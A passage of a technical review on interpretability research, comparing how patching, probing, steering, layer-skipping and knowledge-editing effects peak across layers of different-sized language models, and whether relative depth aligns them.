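The most direct evidence for comparing models by relative depth comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The paper ran the same patching experiment on nine variants of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, patching the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output at each layer. When plotted by layer number, the curves did not line up and were spread over layers 15–35. When plotted by relative depth, recovery from patching the residual stream followed the same S-shaped curve in every model, passing 50% at about 0.65–0.70 and reaching 100% by 0.8. The effect of patching the attention output peaked at 0.6–0.7 in all of them.

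The models differ much less in depth than in size. According to the Qwen3 technical report, models in this range have 28, 36 or 40 layers. If the attention peak stayed at layer 18, its relative depths would be 0.64, 0.50 and 0.45, well outside the observed band. If it stayed ten layers from the end, they would be 0.64, 0.72 and 0.75, only slightly outside. If only the middle stretched, with six layers fixed at the start and two at the end, the peak would move from 0.64 to 0.63. The experiment rules out a fixed layer number, but it can't distinguish proportional stretching from middle stretching.

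*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) examines how seven models represent time horizons from one day to 500 years. At each layer, Gupta and Shenk measured how much the loops in the cloud of activations for the shortest horizons differ from those in the cloud for the longest. When the prompts stated the horizon, this difference peaked at a relative depth of 0.20–0.32 across the seven models and 0.23–0.28 across the four Qwen3 models. Because the Qwen3 models span an eightfold range of parameter counts, Gupta and Shenk conclude that relative depth, not scale, determines where the peak occurs.

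But those four models have only 28 to 40 layers. A peak fixed at layer 8 would fall at relative depths from 0.20 to 0.29, a spread of 0.09. The observed spread was 0.05 and one layer is about 0.03, so the measurement is too coarse to decide between the two rules. Prompt wording shifted the peak more than model size did. When the prompts only implied the horizon, the peak was about 0.23 deeper in six of the seven models, so averaging over both kinds of prompt would broaden the curve within a single model.

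### Mapping the layers of one model to another

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured the prediction error for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at equal relative depths. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one, with the larger model computing its prediction in smaller steps.

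These two models have 28 and 48 layers, which makes them a better test than models with 28 and 40. But the diagonal has to be sharp to rule out the possibility that only the middle layers are stretched. If the first six layers matched one to one, layer 6 of the small model would match layer 6 of the large one instead of layer 10, where the diagonal would put it. That four-layer gap is easy to miss because neighbouring residual streams are similar. The maps also compare only representations, so they can't show that a layer has the same effect on the output in both models.

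*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives some support both to comparing layers by proportional depth and to comparing them by number. By its measure, two layers are similar if they place the same texts near each other. The most similar layers in different models lie at proportional depths overall, but the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one "with little compression". The paper's explanation is that a model of any size has to parse its input. A peak at layer 12 would then fall among these early layers, so it would be better to compare it across models by layer number.

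### Effective depth in Qwen2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where models switch from building up new features to refining a prediction. They used three criteria:

- The cosine criterion marks the layer at which layer outputs stop pointing against the residual stream and start pointing along it.
- The divergence criterion decodes the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, and marks the layer where the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final prediction has fallen to half its maximum.
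- The overlap criterion marks the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems, with layers numbered from 0 and relative depths in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
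| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

Hu and colleagues describe the ratio as stable by the cosine criterion and slightly higher in larger models by the other two. For the cosine criterion, a line fitted to the four models has a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.8 layers, so the layer where the change occurs is almost exactly proportional to the model's depth. For the overlap criterion, the slope is 0.99 and the intercept is −2 layers, so the change occurs about two layers before the end regardless of depth. Different stages of the same model may therefore scale differently with depth, as middle stretching predicts.

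Four models are too few to answer the question, though, and the first two show that factors other than the number of layers matter. They have the same number of layers, but the change comes three layers later in the 7B model by both the divergence and the overlap criterion. The criteria are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning, the divergence criterion puts the change at layer 1 on these problems and at layer 24 on harder ones.

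Problem difficulty could also affect the comparison, because the same problem is harder for a small model. If harder problems used later layers, the small model's curve would shift for that reason alone. Csordás and colleagues tested this by calculating the average layer weighted by importance (the centre used in the variance split), with 20 examples for each level of difficulty. It did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in a question. Hu and colleagues also found broadly similar effective depths on everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and competition problems.

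### Peaks that do not follow relative depth

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found a very different pattern. Manek used linear probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and recorded the relative depth at which each model's probe worked best. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

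| Family | Size | Relative depth of best layer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| | 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| | 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| | 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| | 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| | 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| | 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| | 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 |

As Qwen 2.5 models get larger, the best layer moves from the end of the network to the first or second layer, except in the smallest model. The best layer also moves earlier in Gemma 2, but that trend is based on only three models. Both Llama models peak in the middle. Averaging the Qwen curves on relative depth would mix early, middle and late peaks. The number of layers alone cannot explain the shift, because the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models both have 28 layers but peak at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.56.

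Some of these peaks may be due to chance. The test has 200 items of each kind, so the score of a probe that detects nothing would have a standard error of about 0.03. The best of 40 independent layers would then score about 0.56 by chance, close to the largest Gemma model's 0.59. Manek also used a single test and notes that probes measure what can be decoded, not what the model uses. Decodability and use can peak at different layers even within one model. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that decoding temporal preference worked best at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19–22.

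Relative depth can also fail to line up layers between models with the same number of layers. *MENTIS* (2026) measured, for each prompt, the layer where alignment training had most reorganized a model's internal processing in four 32-layer models. On average, this was layer 29.6 in OLMo-2, 30.1 in Tülu-3, 20.3 in Llama-3.1 and 14.2 in Mistral. *MENTIS* attributes the differences to architecture, but Tülu-3-8B is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so architecture can't explain why those two differ.

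The spread between prompts suggests another explanation. The standard deviation of the peak layer was only about one layer in OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, but 13.4 layers in Llama. Peaks spread evenly over all 32 layers would have a standard deviation of 9.2. A larger value means the peaks cluster towards the two ends of the network, so the mean of 20.3 lies at a depth where few prompts peak. Comparing this mean with the other models' means, on any scale, would be misleading.

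### An attention peak that falls without widening

In the temporal-preference study, the attention peak's location was stable, but its height varied with model size. Patching the best attention layer recovered 86–92% of the effect in the smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) but only 18–30% in those with 4 to 14 billion. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the circuit becomes more distributed with scale, but the average peak could also have been lower because the peak layer varied more between prompts in the larger models.

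But if the peaks were at different layers for different prompts, averaging would have widened the peak as much as it lowered it, so a peak that falls from 0.9 to 0.25 should become 3.6 times as many layers wide. If the peak in a 28-layer model has a standard deviation of one layer, its width at half height is about 0.08 of the model's depth. In a 36-layer model with scattered peaks, the width would be about 0.24. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the peak as narrow in all the models.

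It is harder to exclude, from the peak alone, a mixed case in which about a quarter of the prompts keep the common peak and the others peak anywhere in the network. The average would then have a low, narrow peak on a background of only about 0.05. The residual stream curve provides a check. If attention brings the information to the patched position, each prompt's residual curve should step up at its attention peak, and averaging steps at different layers gives a gradual rise. In both the simple and the mixed case, this rise should be more gradual in the larger models than in the smaller ones, but all nine models follow the same S-shaped curve.

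Weaker effects of single layers therefore fit better. They could have several causes:

- **Smaller steps.** If deeper models do the same work in smaller steps, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, each layer contributes less. But going from 28 to 40 layers would only lower the peak from 0.9 to about 0.6. Dividing the work among neighbouring attention layers would also widen the peak.
- **Several necessary parts.** In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, corrupting the attention output at layer 24 destroyed more than half of the effect, whereas restoring a single attention layer recovered at most about 30%. This is the pattern we would expect if other components have to contribute too.
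- **Unaffected prompts.** The peak would also fall without widening if patching worked fully for a quarter of the prompts and did nothing for the rest. With an average of 0.25, the standard deviation across prompts would be about 0.43, compared with nearly zero if every prompt had the same weak effect.

The drop in height may be partly an artifact. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that the smallest models may fail to distinguish the clean prompts from the corrupted ones, which would make their recovery scores unstable. They did not filter the prompts separately for each model. Most of the drop is between these models and the rest, so the trend depends heavily on the least reliable values. Repeating the comparison with a minimum gap between clean and corrupted results for every prompt would show how much of the drop remains.

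### Checking location before height

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made a similar comparison more carefully. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words in any order instead of predicting the next one. Park and Jo compared two of them with ordinary language models of the same size and depth, so they didn't need to use relative depth. They used Meng and colleagues' tracing method with windows of ten layers. In all four models, recall of facts peaked in the early to middle MLPs at the subject's last token, but the peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models.

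Peak heights are hard to compare if the peaks lie in different places, so Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability it assigned to the right answer. The peak was at the same site in every third. They then compared the models on facts with similar probabilities, because peaks are higher for facts a model is more confident about. The peak in the diffusion model LLaDA was still only 18–57% as high as in Llama 3, and the peak in Dream was 41–72% as high as in Qwen2.5. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

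Their check covers the averaged peak within each third, so individual facts could still peak at different layers. These peaks are both lower and broader, as scatter would make them, unlike the attention peak in the temporal-preference study. But because the window is wide, scatter can lower the averaged peak only so far. If each fact depended on one layer, with the same strength in both kinds of model, even peaks spread evenly over a 32-layer model would leave about 31% of the height, because a ten-layer window covers 31% of the layers. LLaDA falls below this in five of the nine probability ranges, so in at least those ranges the effect at that token must be weaker for individual facts, whether because other layers share the work or because it happens at other tokens. For Dream, scatter with a standard deviation of about five to nine layers would be enough to explain the lower peak.

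### Group averages in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare people. Brains differ in size and shape, so researchers stretch each scan to fit a standard template, much as relative depth stretches models to a standard length. They then average the activity at each point of the template. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* that the same point can belong to the language network in one person and to a different network in another.

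Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, measured how much detail is lost when brain maps are averaged across people. They scanned ten people for about eight hours each and mapped the networks in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and reasoning. In the group average, a network associated with general cognitive control covered 36% of the region and included one large continuous area. In individuals it covered 25% on average, often in separate patches, and only one of the ten had a large continuous area. Sharp boundaries between networks appeared in the individual maps but not in the group map. A second dataset gave similar results, with the network covering 35.5% of the region in the group average and 23.9% in individuals.

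These differences could have been noise, since individual maps are less precise than averages. Two participants had extra scans, so Ladwig and colleagues made two independent maps of each brain. Maps of the same person had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.34 for maps of different people. Repeating the noise draws allows the same check on single-prompt curves.

The individual maps also shared features that averaging hid. In at least nine of the ten people, the same three networks lay next to each other near the front of the region, although their exact positions varied. Models might likewise go through the same stages in the same order but at different depths. A researcher could check whether one peak comes before another in every model without converting the models' layers to a common scale.

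Lipkin and colleagues recommend finding the language areas in each person with a short separate task, then measuring the response to new tasks in those areas. They show that using regions from a group map underestimates the effects. For language models, the equivalent is finding each model's peak layer with one set of prompts and measuring the effect at that layer with another. Peak heights can then be compared between models without assuming how processing stages stretch across different numbers of layers, provided that the peaks belong to the same stage and that each model's sensitivity peaks at the same layer across prompts.

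Where a separate task isn't possible, Lipkin and colleagues offer an atlas based on 806 people. For each point of the template, it gives the share of people in whom that point is among the 10% most responsive to language. A similar plot for layers would show how many prompts or models produce a strong response at each depth, instead of averaging strong and absent responses together. But in a flat curve, noise alone determines which layers are in the top 10%. Lipkin and colleagues checked each person's map by comparing odd-numbered and even-numbered runs, and excluded sessions in which the two were negatively correlated. A plot for layers would need a similar check on every curve.

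## Testing the explanation with further interventions

The rival explanations of a plateau predict different results when the intervention layer is chosen separately for each prompt. If every prompt has one sharp peak at its own depth, intervening at that peak should work far better than using one layer for all prompts. If every prompt's curve is the plateau itself, choosing a layer for each prompt should make no difference. In the 32-layer example, intervening at a fixed layer in the plateau has an average effect of 0.21, while intervening at each prompt's own peak has an effect of 1. In the flat dataset, both figures are 0.21.

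The comparison is only fair if the researcher chooses the layer without seeing the result there. One way is to train a predictor to guess the best layer from a prompt's text, then test it on held-out prompts. A gain shows that the best layer varies predictably with the text. If there is no gain, the result is harder to interpret, because the peaks may be sharp but at depths that the text doesn't predict.

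### Steering each prompt at its own layer

*Where to Steer* reports this comparison for 13 behaviours, including narcissism, short-sightedness and willingness to accept a new goal. Each behaviour has 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. The researchers steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They added the steering vector at seven strengths $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the target answer $y_+$ over the other answer $y_-$:

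$$\log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-) \approx b + s\,\alpha.$$

The slope $s$ is the prompt's steerability. A steerability of 1.5 means that adding one unit of the vector multiplies the odds of the target answer by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

For each behaviour, the fixed layer was the one with the highest mean steerability. The best layer for a single prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Steering each prompt at its own best layer, which the researchers found by trying every layer, raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

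They then trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from a numerical representation of the prompt's text. For each behaviour, they used 40% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The table shows the average steerability on the test prompts, along with a later test on Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. The averaged vector is the mean difference between activations on the two kinds of answer, so at any given layer it is the same for every prompt. Another network computes the tailored vector separately for each prompt.

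| Model | Steering vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Averaged | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| | Tailored | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Averaged | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| | Tailored | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | Averaged | 0.229 | 0.985 | 330% |
| | Tailored | 0.873 | 0.982 | 12% |

The gains of 55% and 86% are so much larger than 19% and 12% partly because they use the highest of 32 or 40 values for each prompt. In the flat dataset with noise of 0.1, this selection bias alone would produce a gain of 78%. The log-probabilities in *Where to Steer* involve no random sampling, so measuring them again would give the same values. But a prompt's steerability at a layer may depend on incidental details, such as its exact wording or which answer comes first, and taking the maximum favours layers where these details happen to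 increase steerability.

The distances between the best layers and the fixed one have the same weakness. Suppose the curves were flat over 15 layers in Llama and 26 in Qwen, with the fixed layer in the middle. Chance alone would then put the best layers an average of 3.7 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

Accidents of this kind don't help a predictor on new prompts, so the held-out gains show that the best layer varies predictably from prompt to prompt. The predictor also worked when the researchers added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although its training data included no such instructions. With the averaged vector, the gains in this test were 14% to 47% in Llama and 12% to 29% in Qwen.

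But a held-out gain doesn't show that individual prompts' curves are sharp. Suppose every prompt responds across the same 12 layers. Half the prompts have an effect of 1.5 in the first six layers and 1.0 in the last six, and the other half have the reverse. Any one of these layers averages 1.25 across prompts, and a perfect predictor of each prompt's best layer reaches 1.5, so the gain is 20% even though every curve is 12 layers wide. Sharp peaks could produce a similar gain if the predictor were poor. In the 32-layer example, finding the peak for only 5% of the prompts and choosing a plateau layer at random for the rest would raise the average from 0.21 to 0.25, a gain of 19%.

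Comparing each prompt's best few layers gives more direct evidence about width. In both of the smaller models, steering at a prompt's second-best or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average, but steering at its fourth-best did not. The sharp bumps in the 32-layer example give the same pattern, with an effect of 0.607 at the second-best and third-best layers and 0.135 at the fourth-best, compared with 0.21 for a fixed layer. In the flat dataset, noise would lift the six highest of the 12 layers above 0.21.

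This favours narrow curves, but not decisively. The fixed layer was the best on average, so it may be somewhat better than a typical layer in the plateau. If its effect were 0.27 instead of 0.21, only three layers would beat it in the flat dataset too. The ranking also doesn't show whether a prompt's three best layers are neighbours, as they would be around a single peak.

Some of the variation in best layer between prompts was unnecessary. The researchers relabelled each training prompt with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best for other prompts. In Llama, this reduced the predictor's choices from about 24 layers to 15, and steerability with the averaged vector rose slightly, from 1.502 to 1.538.

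The large gain in Qwen3-32B mostly reflects how badly the averaged vector worked at the fixed layer, where it moved only 52% of the prompts in the intended direction. A tailored vector at a fixed layer reached 0.873, which is 85% of the way from 0.229 to 0.985. Much of the apparent need for different layers may therefore be a need for different vectors. An averaged vector may work better for some prompts at one layer and for others at another, even if the model processes all of them at the same depth.

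*Where to Steer* includes a toy model with four possible inputs, all of which pass through the same layers. Two respond best to steering at layer 1 and two at layer 2, and steering at the wrong layer makes the behaviour worse. After the layer-1 vector is added, the next step sets negative values to zero. For the first input, this removes a component of the layer-1 vector, but the layer-2 vector is added after this step, so its unwanted component remains. The best layer thus depends on how the vector combines with the input's activations, and a sharp peak in a steering curve need not mark where the model performs the computation.

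### Skipping different layers for different inputs

Researchers trying to make models faster have made a similar comparison, between skipping the same layers for every input and choosing which layers to skip for each one. In *BUDDY*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) skipped each layer of Llama-2-7B in turn and ranked the layers by how much this raised perplexity on each input, with 0 as the least important. Layer 10 had an average rank of 15, but its rank on individual inputs ranged from 0 to 26. The ranks also shifted when the input grew from 256 to 512 tokens, and when the researchers used a different dataset or measure of importance.

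Zhou and colleagues conclude that a layer's importance depends on the input, but ranks exaggerate small differences. Removing any one of 21 layers of this model barely changes perplexity. If many layers have nearly equal effects, tiny differences can move a layer from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. The range of a layer's ranks also tends to widen as researchers add inputs, since it depends on the two most extreme cases.

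The benefit of choosing layers for each input is a better guide, and it was small. Zhou and colleagues trained a router, a small network that selects which layers to run, together with a light fine-tuning of the model. On eight tests of common sense, they compared it with the best of three methods that always skip the same layers:

| Layers skipped | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.53 points | +0.75 points |
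| 8 | +1.24 points | +1.09 points |
| 12 | +0.23 points | +0.04 points |
| 16 | +0.49 points | +0.08 points |

Two other methods that choose layers for each input did worse than the best fixed selection in all of these cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing layers for each input, because *BUDDY* also trains the model differently from the fixed methods and uses a single trained model for all four levels of skipping. Running that same model with its most common selection of layers on every input would isolate this effect.

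The router's decisions also varied less than the ranks suggest. When it had to skip 12 layers, it consistently kept layers 1–8, 16 and 17, and usually skipped layers 14, 23, 25 and 27–30. Its decisions changed most from task to task for layers such as 13, 15 and 21.

In *LayerRoute*, Sikdar (2026) tried to find out what such choices depend on. Sikdar gave each of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a small router that determined whether to skip the layer for a given input. In all ten training runs, the routers marked layers 8–16 as skippable. But Sikdar had set exactly these layers to start below the threshold for running, because otherwise the routers never began to skip anything. The gate values started at 0.27 for these layers and 0.73 for the others, and the averages after training were close to those starting values. The agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence about which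 layers the model can do without.

To check that the routers responded to the input, Sikdar compared each decision with the one the router's fixed bias alone would produce. In layers 8–16, the input changed the decision for a median of 93% of samples. The input therefore affects the decisions, but they may still differ little between inputs. For example, if the bias alone would skip a layer and the input reverses that decision for 93% of samples, the layer runs for nearly all of them. The average speed-up was only 4%, about what skipping one layer in 24 would save.

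The routers chose which layers to skip for each input, but Sikdar could not identify what their choices tracked. The samples came from datasets of tool use and of reasoning, and a probe on the model's activations could easily distinguish the sources. The routers barely used this difference, and training them directly on the source labels didn't reliably change that. Their choices correlated more strongly with input length than with source, but length and source were too closely related in the test data to separate their effects. With the routers skipping layers, perplexity was about 1.1 lower than when the same trained model ran every layer. Sikdar did not compare this with skipping a fixed set of layers, so the result doesn't show whether choosing for each input helped.

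### Removing layers one at a time and together

Intervening on several layers at once gives information that no set of single-layer interventions can provide. For example, removing all three layers of a plateau might lower the right answer's score by 3 on a given prompt. The table shows how much the score falls when a researcher removes only one or two of them.

| How the layers work | Each layer alone | Sum of the three | Two layers together | All three together |
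|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp site, in the middle layer | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 with the middle layer, 0 without it | 3 |
| Redundant layers | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Divided labour, parts add up | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Divided labour, all parts necessary | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Let $c(A)$ be the damage from removing a set of layers $A$. The interaction is the difference between the joint damage and the sum of the separate damages:

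$$I(A) = c(A) - \sum_{l \in A} c(\{l\}).$$

For the three layers together, the interaction is 0 for the sharp site, +3 for redundant layers, 0 when the parts' effects add up, and −6 when all parts are necessary. A positive interaction suggests that layers can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that they depend on each other.

The interaction can't distinguish scattered peaks from computation divided across layers if the researcher averages over prompts first. Suppose a third of the prompts depend on each layer. The average damage is then 1 for any single layer, 2 for any pair and 3 for all three, the same as when every prompt depends equally on all three layers. The difference is visible only in single prompts. For each prompt, the researcher can divide the largest single-layer damage by the damage for all three layers together. This ratio is 1 if the prompt depends on one layer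 and 1/3 if it depends equally on all three, so averaging the ratios over prompts still distinguishes the two cases. As with peak heights, the researcher should choose the layer using half of the repeats and measure its damage on the other half.

A ratio of 1 also occurs when all parts are necessary, but then every layer has a ratio of 1. Restoration is a further check because restoring the sharp site alone recovers the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal misses members of redundant groups and that restoration misses parts that work only together.

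In real models, neighbouring layers can both overlap and depend on each other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines the early MLPs that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The layer 2 MLP therefore seems to compensate partly for the loss of the layer 1 MLP, and it also overlaps with the layer 3 MLP. But the interaction between layers 1 and 3 is negative, as expected if layer 3 uses what layer 1 produces. These figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, so they don't show whether the same layers overlap in every prompt.

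Interactions are usually strongest between layers that are close together. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares the damage from removing groups of layers jointly and separately. Excluding the most critical groups, removing two nearby groups together does more damage than the sum of their separate removals, but the excess nearly disappears when the groups are more than about ten layers apart. In Qwen3-1.7B, the typical gap between the joint damage and the sum was 21% of the joint damage for two groups and 50% for six. Single-layer results therefore become poor predictors of the joint damage as more layers are removed. In the repeated layers in *Accordion*, by contrast, removing neighbours together did less damage than the sum of their separate removals.

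A positive interaction can arise without redundancy. *No Free Swap* reports that skipping three layers of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 22.3%, compared with 17.0% for the sum of the separate increases. Part of the gap exists because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the effects of independent increases in loss multiply, which gives 18.0%. The paper attributes the excess to accumulated disturbance, because removing one layer slightly changes the input of all later ones and makes further removals more damaging. By contrast, the critical groups in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* have large negative interactions because once the model has failed, removing more layers can't make the loss much worse.

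Measures that count answers can reveal something about single prompts even when averaged. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes how a model uses a name as a shortcut to an answer. Blocking the attention connections that carry the name in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of shortcut answers by 41.2 percentage points over 320 items. Blocking them in four neighbouring layers had a larger effect than blocking them in any single layer, and *Deneb-Vritra* concludes that several layers read the name redundantly, each carrying part of it.

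If the layers were fully interchangeable, blocking one would have had no effect. Each answer either follows the shortcut or doesn't, so blocking layer 16 must have changed the answer for at least 41% of the items. The remaining items may need several layers, or each may depend on a single layer other than 16. Blocking each layer and each pair of layers separately for every item would show which.

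### Steering through one layer or many

The same question applies to interventions that add a behaviour. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that, when changed, make a model perform a task, such as translating a word from English to French, without instructions or examples. Each neuron here is a single number in the output of an attention head. The method starts with the neurons that seem most useful individually, then repeatedly adjusts which ones to change and by how much, taking the other changes into account.

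Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 64 neurons gave average accuracies between 0.86 and 0.98, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 without the repeated adjustment. Some of the improvement may come from better strengths for individual neurons, but Ernst and colleagues also found direct signs of interaction between neurons. When they changed pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2, the best strength often differed between the two. Changing some neurons alone lowered the right answer's logit, even though a simple estimate had ranked them among the most helpful.

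When the search was repeated using only the layer at one third of the model's depth, small sets of neurons worked clearly less well than small sets spread over many layers. With 64 or more neurons, the single layer was enough. A researcher can therefore trigger these tasks from one layer if the intervention is large enough.

The advantage of the small distributed sets is weaker evidence for a distributed computation than it seems. A search over all layers has about 30 times more neurons to choose from than a search within one layer, so it should find better ones even if the layers don't work together. The single layer may also have been a poor choice, since the unrestricted search chose its 64 neurons mainly from middle and later layers. A fairer comparison would use the best single layer for each task and give both searches the same number of candidate neurons.

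Each set of neurons also has to work for all the prompts in a task. If some prompts respond at layer 12 and others at layer 18, the best shared set will include neurons from both layers, even though no prompt needs more than one. To test this, a researcher could switch off the changes in one layer at a time and measure the effect on each prompt. If each prompt depends on a single layer, switching off different layers should affect different groups of prompts, whereas if the computation is spread across layers, switching off any one of them should slightly reduce performance on most prompts.

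*Where to Steer* also tests steering at several layers per prompt. With the averaged vector, steering at the predictor's two top-ranked layers raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen. These gains are far short of the doubling we would expect if two equally effective layers acted independently, and adding a third layer lowered steerability slightly. With tailored vectors, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability in both models, so layers that work well separately can work poorly together.

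### Editing facts where tracing finds them

Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing curves to choose the layer at which they edited facts. In the most influential test of whether localization helps with intervention, Hase and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a fact is easier to change at the layers where its own trace is strong. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and used Meng and colleagues' method to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4–9, the usual range for edits, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

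The strength of the tracing effect did not predict editing success. The correlation between them was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

But there was little variation left to explain. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so the 94.7% of variance explained by layer mostly reflects the failure of edits there. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. This left more for the trace to explain, but the trace never added more than about 3 percentage points. It added the most when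 the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost what tracing does. Restricting the analysis to facts with traces in only a few layers made almost no difference.

The proposed explanation is that a strong edit can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If an edit works at almost any layer, choosing the layer separately for each fact would bring no benefit, even if each fact had a sharp peak at its own depth. This limits what we can learn from comparing edits at a fixed layer with edits at layers chosen for each fact.

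Later work supports this for editing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact in three models and five datasets. In most cases, a single fixed layer did nearly as well as each fact's own best layer. In GPT-2 XL on one dataset of questions, for example, the fixed layer had a success rate of 0.9993, against 1.0000 for the individual best layers. The clearest exceptions were on a dataset of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 0.83 against 0.89 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 against 0.93 in Gemma 3. Each fact's best layer was picked after seeing the results, which can only exaggerate the benefit of choosing layers individually, so these small gaps are good evidence that editors gain little from doing so.

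The best fixed layer isn't always the one that tracing suggests. When Datta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL on the biographies, the success rate was 0.69 at the layer chosen by tracing, 0.75 at the layer chosen from the model's gradients, and 0.83 at the best fixed layer. Their gradient method had a higher overall score than tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and editing method in this model. Tracing still did better than choosing a layer at random.

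Other studies have found a closer match between tracing and editing, at least in some models. Park and Jo compared the two across the layers of their diffusion models and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than expected from the traces. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger traces.

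These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared two averaged curves, which can rise and fall together across layers even if the facts with the strongest traces at any given layer are no easier to edit there than the rest. In that case, a tracing curve can help to choose one layer for a whole dataset without helping to choose a layer for each fact.

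Choosing which layers to edit for each input has had mixed results in models that process images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares this approach in Gemma 3 with editing the same layers, selected by tracing, for every input. Choosing layers for each input raised the success rate on the edited questions from 95.22% to 96.00%, but lowered it on rephrased versions from 93.33% to 91.09%.
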